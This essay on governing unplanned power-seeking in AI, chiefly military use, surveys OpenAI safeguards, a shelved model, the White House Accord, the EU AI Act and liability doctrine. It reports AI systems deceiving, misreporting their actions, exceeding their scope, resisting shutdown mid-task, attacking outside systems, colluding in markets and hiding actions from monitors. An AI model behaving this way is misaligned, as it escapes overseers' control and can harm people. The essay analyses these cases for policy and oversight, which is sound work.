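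Later measures cover the response to an alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models train without an internet connection during research, and that the work stops automatically if one reaches the internet anyway. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

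These times suit a data centre better than a battlefield. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover 50 kilometres in the half hour before an alarm, and nearly another kilometre in the 35 seconds after somebody ordered it to stop. If the enemy were jamming its radio, it might not receive the order.

OpenAI has begun to let outsiders check some of this work. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They will work on site under rules about conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. An assessor who can publish has some influence even without a veto, but OpenAI set up the arrangement and no law requires the company to continue it.

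OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, rather than waiting until release. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI. Even an imperfect version would help with unplanned power-seeking, because somebody would have to explain in writing why a training exercise won't reward a model for breaking out of it.

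### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day it published that proposal, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its original task without checking back.

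*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that an AI model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. Both matter for unplanned power-seeking, because a model that exceeds its scope may take control of things nobody gave it, and a model that misreports its actions may leave its users unaware that it has done so.

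Going beyond a task isn't always power-seeking. An assistant that corrects three files when its user asked it to correct one has overstepped, but it hasn't gained any lasting control. If the same model scheduled a brigade's trucks, that habit could lead it to reassign another unit's trucks because its own deliveries were late.

The decision shows that a company can act on such a tendency without settling what causes it. OpenAI only had to show that the model behaved worse than the standard allowed, not that it valued power. The decision also disrupted the company's plans, since it had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex.

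OpenAI's approach works less well as a template for regulation. OpenAI designed the tests, set the standard and judged the result, and outsiders can't tell from its statements how far short of the standard the model fell. Comparing each model with its predecessor prevents a gradual decline but doesn't establish that the predecessor was safe enough. A competitor with a similar model could have released it without breaking any rule against deception or overstepping. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

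### The White House Accord

A day after OpenAI confirmed its decision, President Trump and the heads of six leading AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers.

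Under the first layer, companies should ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". This rule covers power-seeking that nobody designed, such as a model breaking into a computer to finish its task, whatever its instructions were.

The original document had no deadlines. The companies have since agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

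| What each company has promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance | End of January 2027 |

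A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The accord also sets no threshold at which a company must stop training or withdraw a model. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company should fix it, but its own board decides whether it has done enough. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

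The government can put some pressure on the companies. In October, its new AI task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that the task force's first action came after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. Nobody was hurt, but an agency had to deal with applications that came from a test.

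Federal review of new models is even weaker. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies may give security agencies early access to their most capable hacking models, but the agencies can't block a release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government hasn't published its framework for these reviews, so outsiders can't judge whether it tests for loss of control. OpenAI now asks governments to require developers to secure their systems, and a company that spends 20% more on monitoring has a commercial reason to want its competitors to do the same.

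### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's rules are the only ones of these that carry fines, and they largely exclude military AI. Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems that anyone sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, not the organisation, so it applies to private contractors as well as armies. It also covers a system outside the EU market if people in the EU use its output only for those purposes.

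Because of the word "exclusively", the Act applies to a surveillance system that a company sells to both an army and a civilian rescue service. If an army lends its drone software to the police, even temporarily, the Act also applies to the police's use.

The exclusion also refers to AI systems, while the Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it. A company that sells a model to the European public therefore keeps its duties for that model even if an army is also a customer. A company that trained a model for one army and never put it on the EU market would avoid those duties too.

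The EU had a legal reason for this choice, since its treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act's preamble adds that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. The exclusion leaves the problem to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which have produced no binding rules.

California's law on frontier AI, which OpenAI's framework also covers, has a similar gap because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The framework's example of severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, also fits military failures poorly. A drone that ignored a recall and killed ten soldiers across a border might start a war, even if the incident itself came nowhere near either figure.

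### Whether the Pentagon's systems must be "governable"

In February 2020, the U.S. Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that its systems should be governable. Engineers must design them to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This principle is well suited to unplanned power-seeking. If a drone takes over a neighbouring unit's radio channel, the principle applies whether the cause is a software error, a badly chosen reward or a learned preference for control.

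The principle still applied to autonomous weapons in late September 2026, because the department's 2023 directive requires any AI in them to be consistent with the five principles. The update President Trump has ordered could keep, weaken or drop the principle.

The principle is binding mainly within the department. An official who ignores it may have to answer to a superior, but a civilian injured by a runaway drone can't sue under it. The deputy secretary can waive the directive's special reviews for urgent military need. Congress requires the department to report changes to the directive within 30 days. Legislators would therefore learn if the department dropped the principle, but they would have to pass a new law to restore it.

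The principle is also vague about how well disengagement has to work. A usable requirement might be that a drone, even under jamming, stops attacking within five seconds of an order and returns after two minutes without radio contact. The tests should include moments when stopping would most interfere with the system's task. Several language models described earlier resisted shutdown only in the middle of a task and complied once they had finished it. Testers who order a drone back after it has hit its last target therefore learn little about what it would do with one target left.

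An enemy who learns to use a dependable off-switch can ground the whole fleet. That is a reason to protect the switch with codes and test those protections, but not a good reason to omit it, because an enemy who can send the drones false orders could do even more damage if nobody can stop the fleet.

### A general-purpose model adapted for war

Militaries increasingly start from commercial models. Suppose a company sells a language model to the public, a contractor trains it further on military plans, and a brigade then uses it to allocate drones. Different rules apply at each stage:

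| Stage | Main rules | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains and sells the model | EU code, company framework, White House Accord | Behaviour that the contractor's training adds later |
| The contractor adapts it for the army alone | Contract terms and the department's own policies | No independent body has to repeat the tests |
| The brigade uses it to plan and advise | The department's AI principles | The weapons directive's special reviews don't cover advice |
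| It selects and attacks targets by itself | The weapons directive and legal review | The department approves its own systems |

The first transfer of a model to another business matters most. In the EU, a business that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Adapting a model usually takes far less, but a little extra training can change its behaviour a great deal. Anthropic found this when a model its researchers had trained to cheat began attacking simulated outside systems.

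The contractor may also have to train away some of the model's refusals, since an army can't use a planner that declines to discuss attacks. Nobody can be sure in advance that this training would preserve the model's tendency to ask before it exceeds its authority. It is therefore sensible to repeat the tests for overstepping and shutdown after every adaptation, with the tools and permissions the brigade will give the model.

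An earlier American framework, the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, came closer to covering the planning stage. It applies extra safeguards when an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to safety, rights or national security. A model used to recommend where a general sends drones could meet that test even if a person approves every attack. But the memorandum is executive policy, so a later president can withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

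### Sanctions that don't depend on the motive

Tests of one model can also miss what happens when several work together. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents in simulated markets have coordinated to divide commodities or reduce competition without anyone telling them to. Each agent pursued its assigned goal, so an audit of any one agent might have found nothing wrong. In an army, a supply agent and a planning agent might similarly learn to approve each other's requests for more trucks.

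Pierucci and colleagues doubt that training alone can prevent such behaviour, because a capable agent may learn a goal its developers didn't intend and then treat safety instructions as obstacles. They propose adding institutions like those people use to govern one another. Their "governance graph" specifies who may take which actions, what others can observe, the penalty for each violation, and who reviews the evidence.

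Suppose taking ten extra trucks is worth 3 points to the supply agent. If monitors catch it half the time and the penalty is 8 points, the expected penalty is 4 points, so the agent does better to leave the trucks alone. This holds whether the agent values the trucks for its deliveries or for their own sake, so nobody has to find out which. But if it learned to hide the trucks and monitors caught it only a quarter of the time, the expected penalty would fall to 2 points and it would take them.

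The proposal is mainly theoretical, although a companion paper applies it to agents that set prices. It depends on sanctions that affect the agent's behavior and records that the agent can't alter. The first condition may fail if the developers have misjudged the agent's goal. An army could partly avoid this problem by building the software so that it can't reassign more than a certain number of trucks without an officer's signature. That limit works even if losing points doesn't change what the agent does.

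### Responsibility when nobody intended the harm

Suppose a system told to keep a road open destroys a convoy of ambulances because they were blocking it. Its engineers hadn't foreseen this, and its commander had given a lawful order. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime conviction. Prosecutors may be unable to prove either.

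The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that no one could fairly take the blame in such a case. The programmers can't fully predict a machine that learns, the officer didn't choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

That conclusion is too strong where people had good reason to expect the failure. If a test report showed that the system had attacked vehicles blocking the road in 3 of 100 exercises, a commander who read it and sent the system out anyway can't claim surprise. International law already holds commanders responsible in some cases for crimes by their troops that they should have known about. That doctrine concerns human subordinates, so states would have to extend it to machines. National military law also often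 punishes negligence, for example as dereliction of duty.

But a rule that depends on what people knew rewards them for not finding out. An officer who never orders the test has no awkward report to explain. American law gives suppliers a similar incentive. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from liability if they build to specifications the government approved and warn it of any dangers that they know about and it doesn't. A supplier that hasn't looked for power-seeking has nothing to warn about. Making the tests compulsory would remove this advantage, because skipping them would itself be an offence that prosecutors could prove from the records.

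Another answer is to make the state liable even when nobody acted wilfully. In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts", which would make a state responsible for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons. Space law has a precedent in a 1972 convention, which makes a state that launches a satellite liable for damage the satellite does on the ground, with no need to prove fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed compensation and the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars.

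This kind of payment suits unplanned power-seeking because the victims don't have to explain what happened inside the network. But a rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war, and a state that loses few cases in court might never pay. Crootof meant war torts to complement criminal law. With both, the state can compensate the families in the ambulances while a named officer is held criminally responsible for skipping the test.

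OpenAI's framework deals with the missing intention differently. Its definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This lets the company classify an incident without deciding whether a model can commit a crime. But whether a human has committed murder or theft depends partly on intention, so investigators would have to decide which intention to imagine. A military rule could avoid this problem by defining incidents by their results, such as an attack after a recall or the use of unassigned equipment.

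### How much evidence a rule needs

Thorstad argues that governments' concern about existential risk from AI needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that the argument from power-seeking isn't strong enough. His examples of this concern include the British government's 2023 summit and a California bill, SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed. He adds that attention to speculative threats can take priority away from problems such as poverty and global health.

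The usual reply is that precaution doesn't require proof. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992 for environmental harm, holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. If a harm of size *H* has probability *p*, and a rule would prevent a share *s* of it at a cost of *K*, the rule is worth having when

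*psH* > *K*.

Suppose that a weapon that ignores its recall would do $1 billion of damage, and that better tests would prevent half of such failures. Tests that cost $1 million are worthwhile if the probability of the failure is above 0.2%. If a rule with the same benefit cost $200 million, the probability would have to be above 40%. Precaution can therefore justify cheap rules on weak evidence, but expensive rules need stronger evidence.

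Thorstad's demand is strongest when *H* is human extinction. A large enough *H* makes almost any rule worthwhile at almost any probability, so the case for the rule depends on whether the argument for that probability is sound. The demand is much weaker against shutdown tests, incident reports and outside audits. Developers have already seen models enter other companies' systems, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour it had measured, so the case for these measures doesn't rest on theorems about random goals.

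In war, precaution can also favor deploying a weapon sooner, since delaying it to add a safeguard may lead to deaths it would have prevented. The harm from the delay belongs in *K*, and it could be large during an invasion. An army could limit that harm by adapting OpenAI's practice of assuming the worst case when it can't be ruled out. Until tests under jamming showed that a system could be recalled, the army would assume it couldn't, and would use it only where that wouldn't matter much, such as against incoming missiles over the sea.
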